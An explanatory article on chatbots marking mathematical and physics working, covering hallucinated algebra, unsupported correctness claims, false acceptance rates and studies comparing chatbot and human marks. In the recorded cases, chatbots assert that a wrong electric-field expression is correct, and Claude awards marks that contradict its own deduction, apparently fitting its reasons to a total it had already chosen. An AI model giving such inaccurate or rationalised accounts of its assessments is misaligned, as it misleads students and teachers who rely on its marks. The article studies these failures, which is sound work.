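# Hallucinated algebra and unjustified correctness claims when chatbots mark mathematical working

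## What marking a derivation requires, and how a chatbot does it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can mark mathematics. Someone pastes in a question and a student's working, the written steps from question to answer, and the chatbot returns a mark with comments. Software could check final answers long before chatbots arrived, but human markers had to mark working, because the mark depends on how the student reached the answer as well as on the answer itself. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that companies train on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They will comment on a derivation in almost any branch of mathematics or physics without special training on the problem.

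A chatbot's comments, like a human marker's, are sometimes false. The chatbot may mark a wrong expression as correct, fail to notice that the student left out a term, or credit a step that the student never wrote. It may also call a step correct without giving a reason.

### Four lines of algebra

Suppose a question asks for the solutions of (x + 3)² = 10x + 9, and a student hands in this:

1. (x + 3)² = 10x + 9
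2. x² + 9 = 10x + 9
3. x² = 10x
4. x = 0 or x = 10

Squaring x + 3 gives x² + 6x + 9, so line 2 is missing the 6x, an error called a dropped term. The right answers are 0 and 4. The student got the 0 by luck, because 6x is 0 when x is 0.

A marker has to check whether each line follows from the one before. For line 2, that means expanding the bracket again. Comparing the script with a sample solution is quicker but misleading, because lines 2, 3 and 4 all differ from the sample even though the student's only mistake is in line 2. Lines 3 and 4 each follow from the line before.

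The marker must also recognise correct work that looks unfamiliar. One student may write x(x − 4) = 0 where the sample has x² = 4x. Another may set u = x + 3, reach u² − 10u + 21 = 0, and find u = 3 or 7, so x = 0 or 4, sharing hardly a line with the sample. Both have earned full marks. The English examination board OCR gives this rule for unforeseen methods in *Clarification to mark schemes for GCSE Mathematics* (2025): "as far as possible equivalent marks for equivalent work".

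Marking also involves giving partial credit. A mark scheme lists the steps or results that earn marks, usually with a sample solution. A reference solution is a worked solution without the list of marks. AQA, another English board, publishes its mark schemes for the GCSE, the exam that pupils take at about sixteen. Its *GCSE Mathematics 8300/3F Foundation Tier Paper 3 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) gives method marks for a correct method that could lead to the answer, and accuracy marks for correct results that follow from such a method. It also gives follow-through marks for correct working after an earlier mistake. In one question, pupils solve 4(2d − 5) = 28, and the answer is d = 6. A pupil who wrongly expands the bracket to get 6d − 5 = 28 loses the first method mark. If the pupil then writes 6d = 33 and d = 33/6, they still earn the second method mark and the accuracy mark, and so score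 two out of three despite the wrong answer. A similar scheme for the quadratic above would give the student nothing for line 2 and one mark each for lines 3 and 4.

Policies differ on how far follow-through should extend. AQA allows it only where the mark scheme provides for it. For a genuine miscopy, AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) lets the student keep the method marks. A candidate who copies 12.5 as 15.2 and then works correctly gets three marks out of four, and AQA comments that the slip had not made the question any easier. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a generous practice on an exam for several hundred students, in which teaching assistants rechecked later calculations using the student's own wrong value and typically gave full credit from there on.

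Others are stricter. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that used 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. The human marker gave it one mark out of five, judging that the wrong number invalidated the field and everything after it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it four. AQA's rule on misreads would take off two marks at most, which is closer to the chatbot's mark. A chatbot and a human can therefore differ by three marks out of five without either using false algebra, so not every such gap is a failure by the chatbot. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer failure, in which Gemini 3 Pro awarded follow-through credit for logic that was nowhere in the student's script.

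### From prompt to mark

A user tells a chatbot how to mark a derivation by writing a prompt, the text the model receives before it responds. Mok, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used a typical prompt for university physics in *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*. It begins "You are a top professor of physics", states how many marks each part carries, and includes instructions to give whole-number marks and "concise general feedback". The problem and three solutions follow. One version contained nothing more, and was used for blind marking, which means marking without a mark scheme or reference solution. The other version added the mark scheme and instructions to accept equivalent expressions and sound alternative methods. Neither version included an instruction to check each line.

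Mao and colleagues write the marking task as a function, (ŷ, E) = M(P, R, S). The model M takes a problem P, a reference solution with its step-by-step marks R, and a student's response S. It returns a mark ŷ and a rationale E, the explanation that goes with the mark.

The process inside M is the same as when a chatbot writes a poem. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The chatbot produces both a mark of 3 out of 3 and the words "the expansion is correct" this way. Because of the randomness, the same script can get different marks on different runs. Mok and colleagues ran each prompt five times (three for GPT-4) and averaged the results, which reduces chance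 variation but doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time.

This loop produces a mark whether or not the model has checked the working line by line. The model may compute something that amounts to such a check while it processes the script, and a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, may well redo the algebra in full. The order of the output also matters. Mao and colleagues describe their method as reasoning first and scoring second, but the template they print puts the score before the explanation. Unless the model has reasoned beforehand, an explanation written after the score comes too late to affect it.

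*RefGrader* (2025), a system for marking competition proofs, prompts the model to check every substep against a list of error types, then search for places where each error recurs later in the proof. These instructions make the model much more likely to write out a check, but they don't ensure that the check is correct, because the model generates it the same way as the rest of its output.

Human markers can also skip a check or misread an answer. In the chemistry examination, a student wrote the product of a mercury decay as Ti (titanium) instead of Tl (thallium). The AI marked it wrong, but a teaching assistant gave full credit, probably because they read the i as an l.

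Marking handwritten work can also fail when the model misreads the page. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a user can photograph the working. If the student wrote x² + 9 and the model reads it as x² + 6x + 9, the model has corrected the error before marking begins. This is called over-correction, and the model would then pass the work even if it checked the algebra flawlessly.

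### Two failures that come apart

Hallucinated algebra is mathematics that a marker states or credits even though it is false or not in the student's working. An unsupported correctness claim is a statement that a step or result is right, made without checking that it is. The two often occur together. For example, a chatbot that responds to line 2 above with only "correct expansion" makes both errors, and chatbots did much the same in transcripts from University College London.

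If line 2 of the script instead correctly reads x² + 6x + 9 = 10x + 9 and the chatbot again replies "correct expansion", the comment is true and contains no false algebra. But it is still unsupported, and a student cannot distinguish it from the identical comment on the incorrect line.

Mok and colleagues report a real case of false algebra with no claim of correctness. The problem concerned a mass m hanging from a rope around a disc of mass M, and the mark scheme gave the acceleration as mg/(m + ½M). The solution had an untidy expression that simplifies to 2mg/(M + 2m), which is the same fraction with numerator and denominator doubled. GPT-4, working from the mark scheme, wrongly stated that the final expressions were incorrect as grounds for deducting marks, and gave two out of seven.

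Asking a chatbot for reasons helps with unsupported claims, but the reasons themselves can be hallucinated algebra. For example, it could defend line 2 by asserting that the square of a sum is the sum of the squares. A reader could at least see where the reasoning went wrong.

### Measuring a marker

When the verdict is either right or wrong, a marker can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is passing wrong work, and false rejection is failing right work. The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* scripts that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of *right* scripts that fail.

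Take an invented class of 100 scripts, 90 of them right.

| | Chatbot passes | Chatbot fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right scripts | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong scripts | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The chatbot's verdict is correct on 91 scripts, so its accuracy is 91%. A marker who passed every script unread would score 90%. The chatbot's false rejection rate is about 2%, but its false acceptance rate is 70%, meaning that it told seven of the ten students with flawed work that their work was correct.

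If the same chatbot marked a weaker class, with 50 right scripts and 50 wrong ones, and its success rates on right and wrong scripts stayed the same, its accuracy would drop to 64%. The share of scripts it passed would fall only from 95% to 84%, although the share that deserved to pass would fall from 90% to 50%. A teacher watching only the pass rate would think the weaker class was doing fairly well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, a model that calls everything correct and so reports a perfect score whatever the truth. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that plain accuracy rewards guessing the more common category. Balanced accuracy instead averages the success rates on right and wrong work, which gives 64% in the invented class, against 50% for passing everything.

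The invented figures are plausible. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so overall accuracy stayed high. These figures don't carry over to mathematics, because they come from programming feedback and from models dating from 2025 or earlier, but high overall accuracy can hide missed errors in any subject where errors are rare. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. That is a share of errors, and it can't be converted into a false acceptance rate without knowing how many answers were wrong.

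For partial credit, researchers use other measures, which compare the chatbot's mark with a human's on the same script, usually as percentages of the marks available. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the two marks, regardless of which is higher. Correlation, written r, measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, and is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line. Researchers also fit a line to the marks, with the human's on the horizontal axis and the chatbot's on the vertical. If the chatbot agrees with the humans, the slope is 1 and the intercept, the mark it gives where humans give zero, is 0.

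Correlation alone can make a chatbot look much better at marking than it is. If a chatbot halved every human mark out of 100 and added 50, its marks would have a correlation of 1 with the human marks. But work worth 0 would get 50, work worth 40 would get 70, and only perfect work would get the right mark. The chatbot would be over-marking, which means giving more marks than human markers give the same work, and it would over-mark the weakest students most.

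Two models from late 2025 show the same thing more mildly. Donaldson and colleagues gave both a mark scheme and the same physics solutions. ChatGPT-5.1 had the higher correlation with human marks, 0.92 against 0.87 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and a slightly lower mean absolute error, 9.15 points against 9.50. But the line relating its marks to human marks had a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of 31, while the line for DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of 2. On those lines, a solution that humans gave zero would get about 31% from ChatGPT-5.1 and 2% from DeepSeek-V3.2. For false acceptance, that difference matters more than the difference in correlation.

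Statistics based on a chatbot's marks can be unreliable even when those marks agree closely with human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested whether comparisons based on a model's scores find differences that do not exist. For most agreement measures on rating scales, they did so too often even when agreement was 0.90, and the problem went away only above 0.99. All these figures depend on taking the human mark as correct, and Mok and colleagues warn that it may not be.

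### A first trial in 2023

In April 2023, *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?* (Kortemeyer, 2023) compared GPT-4's marks with Kortemeyer's on 25 solutions to one problem about a discharging capacitor. Versions of GPT had written the solutions, and Kortemeyer was the only human marker. GPT-4 marked each solution about 15 times on a scale from 0 to 4, for argument, symbolic work, numerical result and straightforwardness.

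GPT-4's total marks correlated well with the human ones (r² of 0.83, so r of about 0.91). Kortemeyer reports that GPT-4 gave almost 0.9 points more on average, but that figure looks like the intercept of the fitted line, 0.886. On that line, a solution worth nothing gets 0.9 and a perfect one gets 4.0, so GPT-4 was generous to the weakest solutions and the true average difference must be smaller. Agreement was worst on symbolic correctness (r² of 0.41), where GPT-4 gave much higher marks than Kortemeyer did. GPT-4's written feedback sounded plausible but was often wrong. It reported an error in one solution's numerical result, which was correct, and approved the equations in another that started from the wrong formula, the one for a charging capacitor.

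## Recorded cases: wrong expressions that chatbots called correct

In Kortemeyer's 2023 trial, GPT-4 approved equations that started from the wrong capacitor formula. Mok and colleagues at University College London published a later case in enough detail for a reader to redo the algebra. In that case, four chatbots marked the same wrong expression for an electric field, and all praised it.

GPT-4 wrote the wrong expression. Using real students' work would have required their consent, so Mok and colleagues had GPT-4 write three solutions to each of 30 problems between mid-February and 1 March 2024. In the marking prompt, they told the chatbots that students had written the solutions. GPT-4 marked the solutions in early March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in June and July.

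### The field above one end of a charged line

A straight line of length L carries a constant charge λ per unit length. The 14-mark question asks for the electric field (the force on a unit charge) at a distance d above one end of the line. It then asks what the field becomes when d is much larger than L, and what that means physically.

Put the line on the x-axis from x = 0 to x = L, and the point at height d above x = 0. A short piece of the line at position x carries charge λ dx and lies √(x² + d²) from the point. By Coulomb's law its field there has strength λ dx / (4πε₀(x² + d²)), where ε₀ is a physical constant. If the charge is positive, the field points away from the piece. Going from the piece to the point means going back by x and up by d, so a fraction −x/√(x² + d²) of the strength acts along the line and a fraction d/√(x² + d²) acts upwards. Adding up all the pieces gives the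 two integrals in the mark scheme:

E_x = −(λ/4πε₀) ∫₀ᴸ x dx / (x² + d²)^(3/2)

E_z = (λd/4πε₀) ∫₀ᴸ dx / (x² + d²)^(3/2)

Both have exact answers. The derivative of −1/√(x² + d²) is x/(x² + d²)^(3/2), so the first integral comes to 1/d − 1/√(L² + d²). The derivative of x/(d²√(x² + d²)) is 1/(x² + d²)^(3/2), so the second comes to L/(d²√(L² + d²)). Multiplying by the constants in front gives the two components of the field:

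E_x = (λ/4πε₀d) × (d/√(L² + d²) − 1)

E_z = (λ/4πε₀d) × L/√(L² + d²)

E_x is negative because the line lies entirely to the right of the point and pushes a positive charge to the left.

### The dropped component

GPT-4's solution ended with a single expression:

E = 0.141047395886939 · L · λ / (√π · ε₀ · d² · √(L²/d² + 1))

The decimal is 1/(4√π), so together with the √π in the denominator it makes 1/(4π). The rest of the denominator, d²√(L²/d² + 1), equals d√(L² + d²). The expression is therefore exactly E_z. (The long decimal looks like the output of a computer algebra program. If so, the software did its integral correctly and the mistake was in what GPT-4 asked it to integrate.)

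The solution has no E_x, because GPT-4 assumed that the sideways parts of the field cancel. Physicists often use cancellation of this kind. A figure in *Chapter 5. Electric Charges and Fields*, part of a University of Central Florida online textbook, shows a charged surface where some components cancel and the net field points straight up. The same thing happens above the middle of a charged line, where each piece on the left has a partner on the right. Above one end, the pieces have no partners and the sideways parts of their fields all point the same way, so the sideways total cannot be zero. A marker can see this without an integral or a figure, because the words "above one end" in the question specify the geometry.

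When L = d, the true field has an upward component of 1/√2, or 0.707, and a sideways component of 0.293, in units of λ/4πε₀d. Its strength is √(0.707² + 0.293²) = 0.765, and it leans 22.5° from the vertical. GPT-4's answer omits the sideways component, so its field has a strength of 0.707 and points straight up, making it about 8% too weak and 22.5° off in direction.

The error grows as the point gets closer to the line.

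| Distance from the line | Error in direction | Shortfall in strength |
|---|---|---|
| d = 10L | 2.9° | 0.1% |
| d = L | 22.5° | 7.6% |
| d = L/10 | 42.1° | 25.9% |
| d far smaller than L | approaches 45° | approaches 29.3% |

### Why the limit comes out right

The second part of the question, on large d, looks like a good test of the answer to the first part. From far away, a short charged line should look like a point with charge λL. When d is much larger than L, √(L² + d²) is almost equal to d, so E_z approaches λL/(4πε₀d²), the field of a point charge.

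The correct answer has the same limit. For large d, E_x is close to −λL²/(8πε₀d³), which shrinks faster than E_z. The ratio of the two is about L/(2d), or half a percent at a distance of 100 line lengths. A marker who checks only the limit will pass GPT-4's expression, because the term GPT-4 dropped vanishes in that limit. Checking the units doesn't reveal the omission either, since each component has the units of an electric field by itself.

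### Four chatbots without a mark scheme

GPT-4, marking blind, gave the solution 13 marks out of 14 and wrote that the "final expression for the electric field is correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave 13 and called the solution an "accurate derivation of the electric field expression". GPT-4o gave 11 and listed "Correct setup of the integral and appropriate integration steps" among the solution's merits. Mok and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro also suggested the calculations were completely correct.

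The statements from GPT-4 and Claude are false, and neither quoted remark comes with a reason, so each is both hallucinated algebra and an unsupported correctness claim. GPT-4o's remark is harder to classify. The integral for E_z was set up correctly and the steps that followed were fine, so the remark is true of the integral in the solution, but the problem needs two integrals. A marker who checks only the calculations on the page will approve nearly all of this solution, and so also has to check whether anything is missing.

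GPT-4 also praised the solution for considering the limit of large d and arriving at a point charge. That part of its feedback is true. Taking this limit is the closest thing to a check in any of the quoted remarks, but it can't detect the dropped component.

A blind marker doesn't know how the mark scheme divides the 14 marks, so its mark can't be expected to match the scheme exactly. But GPT-4 and Claude gave 13, so they took off at most one mark for leaving out a component of the field. The scheme gives three marks for setting up the integral for E_x alone.

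Gemini's feedback also included the incorrect claim that the field "could be simplified further to" λ/(2πε₀d). That formula gives the field of an infinitely long wire. It follows from the components above, because a point beside an infinite wire has an endless half-line on each side, each half contributes λ/(4πε₀d) upwards, and the two sideways parts cancel. GPT-4's assumption about cancellation would have been right for an infinite wire.

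No simplification could turn the solution into that formula, because the solution depends on L and the formula doesn't. Gemini's version gives 2.6 times the true field strength at d = L and about 20 times at d = 10L. The ratio keeps growing with d because the true field falls off as 1/d² and Gemini's as 1/d. A student who took the advice would have replaced an expression that had one correct component and the correct limit with one that had neither. Mok and colleagues describe the mistake as a 2 in the denominator that should be a 4, but with that change the formula would still lack the factor containing L.

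Gemini also suggested that the solution might mention the multipole expansion, which writes the field of any group of charges as a series, starting with the field of a point charge (the monopole term) and adding corrections that shrink faster with distance. Mok and colleagues consider the suggestion irrelevant to marking an exam answer, though perhaps useful to a student who is revising. It was more relevant than that, because Gemini would have found the error if it had worked out the next term, the dipole term. If the expansion is centred on the end of the line below the point, the dipole term's component along the line is −λL²/(8πε₀d³), which is the large-distance form of the E_x that GPT-4 left out. Gemini instead wrote that the "only minor improvement" would be to state that dl = dx, a point of notation.

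### The same solution with a mark scheme

Mok and colleagues then gave the chatbots the mark scheme and published two of the results for this solution. Claude gave 11 marks and GPT-4 gave 4. The table compares these marks with a plain reading of the scheme, in which the solution earns every mark that doesn't depend on E_x. The table's items come from the published part of the scheme and from GPT-4's itemised response. The two marks for the limit are what is left of the 14 after the other items are counted.

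| Item | Available | Plain reading | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Coulomb's law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting up the integral for E_x | 3 | 0 | not listed | 0 |
| Setting up the integral for E_z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluating E_x | 2 | 0 | not listed | 0 |
| Evaluating E_z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Full expression for the field | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit and its meaning | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
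| Total | 14 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

Claude identified the error this time and listed a one-mark deduction for "No x-component considered". Yet it also awarded the mark for the full expression, commenting that the expression was not in the exact form given in the scheme. These judgements contradict each other, because an expression with no x-component describes a different field, not the same field in another form.

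Claude's deductions were also oddly sized, with two marks off for excessive precision, presumably the fifteen decimal places, and only one for the missing component. The prompt had asked for deductions for inappropriate precision, so the two marks had some basis. But the scheme assigns five marks to E_x, and Claude's list omits those items. The list includes two marks for simplifying the limit and two more for interpreting it, which is twice what the scheme seems to allow. The marks Claude awarded add up to 11, and subtracting its three marks of deductions from 14 also gives 11, so it apparently used the deductions to explain a total it already had. Mok and colleagues considered 11 very high for a solution with such a large error. Elsewhere in their data, chatbots also mentioned mistakes and then hardly penalised them.

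GPT-4, by contrast, marked more strictly. Given the mark scheme, it identified that the solution had no integral for E_x and gave no marks for the two items that depend on one. It also withheld two marks for evaluating E_z, on the grounds that the final expression seemed to imply a correct evaluation but the full working was missing. A strict examiner might defend that decision, but the zero for the limit is harder to defend. GPT-4 marked the numerical factor as wrong, but if the solution carried its constant 0.141…/√π into the limit, the factor was correct and GPT-4 failed to recognise 1/4π in decimal form.

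The mark scheme cut GPT-4's mark for this solution from 13 to 4, and the plain reading of 8 is roughly midway between them. With the scheme, GPT-4 no longer wrongly accepted the whole expression, because it didn't have to think of the second component itself. It was still not good at telling whether two expressions are equal.

### A correct solution marked wrong

The pulley problem shows that weakness more clearly. A mass m hangs from a rope around a disc of mass M and radius R, and the solution must give the acceleration a, the tension T in the rope and the angular acceleration α of the disc. GPT-4 rejected a correct but untidy expression for a and gave the solution two marks out of seven. The results for T and α show that GPT-4 needed little algebra to see that the solution was right.

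Gravity pulls the mass down and the rope pulls it up, so mg − T = ma. The rope exerts a torque TR on the disc, and a uniform disc has moment of inertia ½MR², so TR = ½MR²α. Since the rope doesn't slip, a = αR, and the torque equation becomes T = ½Ma. Substituting this into the first equation gives mg = (m + ½M)a, and all three answers in the scheme follow from that.

The solution being marked reached the same answers. Its expression for a is the tension T multiplied by 2 and divided by M, left unsimplified, which suggests that its author found T first and then used a = 2T/M.

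| Quantity | Mark scheme | Solution as written | Both simplify to |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | ½Mmg/(m + ½M) | mgM/(M + 2m) | Mmg/(M + 2m) |
| a | mg/(m + ½M) | 2 · [mgM/(M + 2m)] / M | 2mg/(M + 2m) |
| α | mg/((m + ½M)R) | 2 · [mgM/(M + 2m)] / (MR) | 2mg/((M + 2m)R) |

Two steps are enough to match every row. First, doubling the top and bottom of the scheme's fractions turns m + ½M into M + 2m. Second, M cancels from the top and bottom of the solution's expressions for a and α. A marker can put in numbers instead of doing the algebra. With m = 1 and M = 2, both versions give a = g/2 and T = g/2.

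GPT-4 gave no marks for solving the simultaneous equations, because "the final expressions are incorrect". It also gave none for the relation between linear and angular acceleration, commenting that "this was incorrectly derived". The second claim is even easier to refute than the first, because checking it requires no simplification. The relation is α = a/R, and the solution's expression for α is its expression for a with an extra R in the denominator.

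According to Mok and colleagues, when GPT-4 marked more harshly than humans, it was mostly because of this kind of rigidity, when it failed to recognise an equivalent expression or kept too closely to the sample solution. They attribute leniency to false statements about algebra. In the field problem, Claude treated two different expressions as equivalent, while GPT-4 made the opposite error in the pulley problem. A stricter prompt might reduce errors like Claude's, but it would not improve the marking of a solution like the pulley one and could easily make it worse.

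The prompt may have contributed to both errors. It told the chatbots to allow equivalent expressions as long as they were reasonable, and explained "reasonable" as "close to the same form", which is a strange test of equivalence. GPT-4's E_z resembles one term of the correct answer, while the pulley solution has a fraction inside a fraction and looks nothing like the mark scheme. A chatbot that judged by resemblance would be too generous to the field solution and too harsh on the pulley solution, as these chatbots were. This explanation is only a guess, because the chatbots also approved the field solution when the prompt had no such rule.

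### How far the transcripts go

One transcript is enough to prove that a failure can happen. In these transcripts, the chatbots praised a final expression in general terms and didn't state any check. Claude also made a correct observation, but it had almost no effect on the mark.

These cases can't show how often chatbots called wrong expressions correct. Mok and colleagues had four chatbots mark 90 solutions three or five times each, both blind and with the scheme, which produced over 3,000 marks. They chose the field solution as one of the most typical examples and write that there were many more. But authors tend to print clear examples, and a handful of them isn't enough to work out a rate. The marks for all 90 solutions show that the chatbots were lenient on average when marking blind, but not how many false statements came with those marks. Some failures are missing from the data because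 Mok and colleagues corrected totals that a chatbot had added up wrongly and reran the prompt when a chatbot repeated it instead of answering.

The transcripts also don't explain the failure. GPT-4 may have made the same false assumption about symmetry when writing the solution and again when marking it, but that wouldn't explain Claude's marking, since Claude had not written the solution. The chatbots may have left out the sideways component, or they may have included it and treated it as cancelling. The feedback would look much the same in both cases, especially as the prompt asked for concise, general feedback. The prompt also contained three solutions at once, so the marks for one may have depended on the other two. For this reason, Donaldson and colleagues, who continued the work at the same university, later switched to one solution per prompt.

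All of this marking took place in 2024, so the case is dated. In late 2025, Donaldson and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 solve 18 of the same 30 problems, and the models averaged between 96.6% and 100% in every topic. When the researchers tested these models as markers, they left out twelve problems, including the field problem, which is identifiable as the only electromagnetism problem worth 14 marks. They kept the pulley problem, identifiable by its seven marks, but used new solutions written by GPT-4o.

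The later work does include a different kind of omission. One handwritten script on special relativity lacked a required step, the Lorentz transformation that converts a particle's energy and momentum from one observer's frame to another's. All five models, including GPT-4o, had the mark scheme and gave the script 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part. Donaldson and colleagues attribute the agreement to the lack of any partial working to interpret. The missing step left a visible gap in that script, whereas in the field solution GPT-4 had given a reason for leaving the component out and then finished with a formula that looked complete.

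## Chatbot marks against human marks on physics solutions

Three studies compared chatbots' marks with human marks on large numbers of AI-written physics solutions. Two are from University College London and use some of the same physics problems. The third is from Durham University, where researchers also had models mark against a deliberately wrong solution.

### Ninety solutions and four human markers

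Four graduate students marked all 90 of GPT-4's solutions with the mark scheme, and Mok and colleagues averaged the four marks for each solution. For each chatbot, they then fitted a line that predicts its mark from the human mark x, with both marks as percentages. The table gives each line and the mark it predicts for a solution that humans mark at 20%.

| Chatbot | Line, blind | Mark for work worth 20% | Line, with mark scheme | Mark for work worth 20% |
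|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30x + 68 | 74 | 0.45x + 55 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37x + 62 | 69 | 0.50x + 52 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37x + 60 | 67 | 0.64x + 38 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56x + 42 | 53 | 0.92x + 7 | 25 |

When marking blind, Claude would give 74% to work worth 20% and 92% to work worth 80%, so a 60-point gap between two students would shrink to 18 points. For a perfect solution, all eight lines give between 97% and 102%, so the leniency is almost entirely towards flawed work.

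One could try to correct for the leniency by subtracting the line's intercept from the chatbot's mark and dividing by the slope. For Claude's blind marks, this turns 80% into 40% and 83% into 50%, so a variation of three points becomes ten. A mark of 62% becomes −20%. Mok and colleagues tried the correction on GPT-4's marks, got results above 100% and below zero, and decided against using it. The correction also doesn't change the comments, so a student could get a mark of 40% with a comment saying the calculations are correct.

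Consistent marks aren't necessarily more accurate. Claude gave each solution nearly the same mark on every run, while GPT-4o's marks varied much more. Yet GPT-4o's blind marks correlated more strongly with the human marks (0.72) than Claude's did (0.64).

### Newer models, one solution at a time

For their marking tests, Donaldson and colleagues took three GPT-4o solutions to each of 18 problems. Six models marked these 54 solutions in March 2025, and four newer ones marked them in January 2026. The table shows results for eight of the ten models, all marking with the mark scheme. The other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, had slopes no higher than 0.31.

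| Model | Marked in | Mean absolute error (points) | Fitted line | Mark for work worth 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 19.1 | 0.23x + 79 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | 20.8 | 0.15x + 82 | 85 |
| o1 | 2025 | 19.1 | 0.11x + 88 | 90 |
| o3-mini-high | 2025 | 11.3 | 0.69x + 31 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2026 | 12.6 | 0.76x + 17 | 32 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 2026 | 9.2 | 0.69x + 31 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 7.6 | 0.90x + 10 | 28 |
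| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 9.5 | 0.96x + 2 | 21 |

Marks from o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, carried very little information about the quality of a solution, since the line relating them to human marks rises only from 88% for worthless work to 99% for perfect work. On one electromagnetism problem, GPT-4o marked its own solutions 88.9 points higher than humans did.

Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest error of the newer models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the fitted line closest to perfect agreement, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such a line. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked one electromagnetism problem and one quantum mechanics problem about 31 points lower than the humans did. Almost none of the older models under-marked any problem.

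The line relating ChatGPT-5.1's marks to human marks is practically the same as the line for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from about ten months earlier. ChatGPT-5.1's marks scatter less around the line (the correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.92), but it marks weak work just as generously.

The researchers changed the prompt between the two rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the newer models. In 2025 each prompt contained all three solutions to a problem, and in 2026 it contained one. Donaldson and colleagues suspected that the first solution in a batch sets the standard for the others, and that models overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. No model marked the typed solutions both ways, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from that of the newer models. Batching can't explain all the differences in results, though, because GPT-4 reached a slope of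 0.92 in the 2024 study and o3-mini-high reached 0.69 in 2025, both while marking three solutions at a time.

Both studies tested GPT-4o with a mark scheme. For work that human markers gave 20%, the line fitted to GPT-4o's marks predicts 51% in the first study and 83% in the second. The studies used different solutions and human markers, and OpenAI may also have changed the model between them. A fitted line therefore applies only to the model and scripts it was fitted to, which is another reason not to use it to correct marks elsewhere.

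In the second study, the researchers marked the first of each three solutions in full and scanned the other two for key steps. They went back to mark all three in full only if they saw an error. Any error they missed would have made the human mark too high and hidden some of the over-marking.

### Handwritten scripts with deliberate mistakes

Donaldson and colleagues also handwrote solutions, some perfect and some containing common student misconceptions, and had five models mark them one at a time. On the perfect scripts, several models' marks almost matched the human ones, and GPT-4o's were the closest. This takes little skill, because giving every script full marks would produce the right mark for a perfect one. On the imperfect scripts, GPT-4o's error grew more than any other model's, and ChatGPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models did better. GPT-4o was no longer marking in batches, so this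 difference is some evidence that the models themselves had improved.

DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both kinds of script. It couldn't process images directly, so it relied on a separate tool to turn the handwriting into text.

Marking errors on the imperfect scripts varied most in electromagnetism and least in classical mechanics. Overall, they were slightly generous, especially where the human mark was low. Some of the differences are matters of judgement. One script calculated how much of a particle beam passes a sudden step in potential energy and how much bounces back. GPT-4o gave it 17 out of 17, and its final expressions were correct. The human marker gave it 15 because it defined two quantities loosely and condensed some of the algebra.

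### What a mark scheme changes

In the 2024 study, the mark scheme improved all four chatbots' marking and raised its correlation with the human marks by 0.085 on average. GPT-4 improved most, but Claude still gave 64% to work worth 20%.

The results of the 2025 round are less clear. Donaldson and colleagues dropped blind marking from later tests because, they write, the models became much less reliable without a mark scheme. Their figures only partly support that claim. Without the scheme, the mean absolute error rose from 19.1 to 21.0 points for GPT-4o and from 11.3 to 13.9 for o3-mini-high. But it fell from 20.8 to 18.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 19.1 to 17.5 for o1, whose slope also rose from 0.11 to 0.33. They suggest that a scheme may overload the prompt for some models, which is plausible when the prompt already holds three solutions but remains untested.

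The Durham results are more consistent. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, used 1,151 questions from GCSE papers, A-level papers (exams English pupils take at about eighteen) and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers for an earlier project. Three people marked each answer, and the majority decided the reference mark. Five models from late 2025 then marked the answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. The human markers had also worked from a reference solution rather than a mark scheme.

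The table gives each model's mean absolute error as a fraction of the marks available. Most questions carried one or two marks. On a one-mark question the error is either 0 or 1, so a figure of 0.12 means roughly one wrong verdict in eight.

| Model | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
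| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Having the correct solution helped every model. The human markers' figure was 0.051, but this makes them look better than they were, because each marker's vote counted towards the majority they were measured against.

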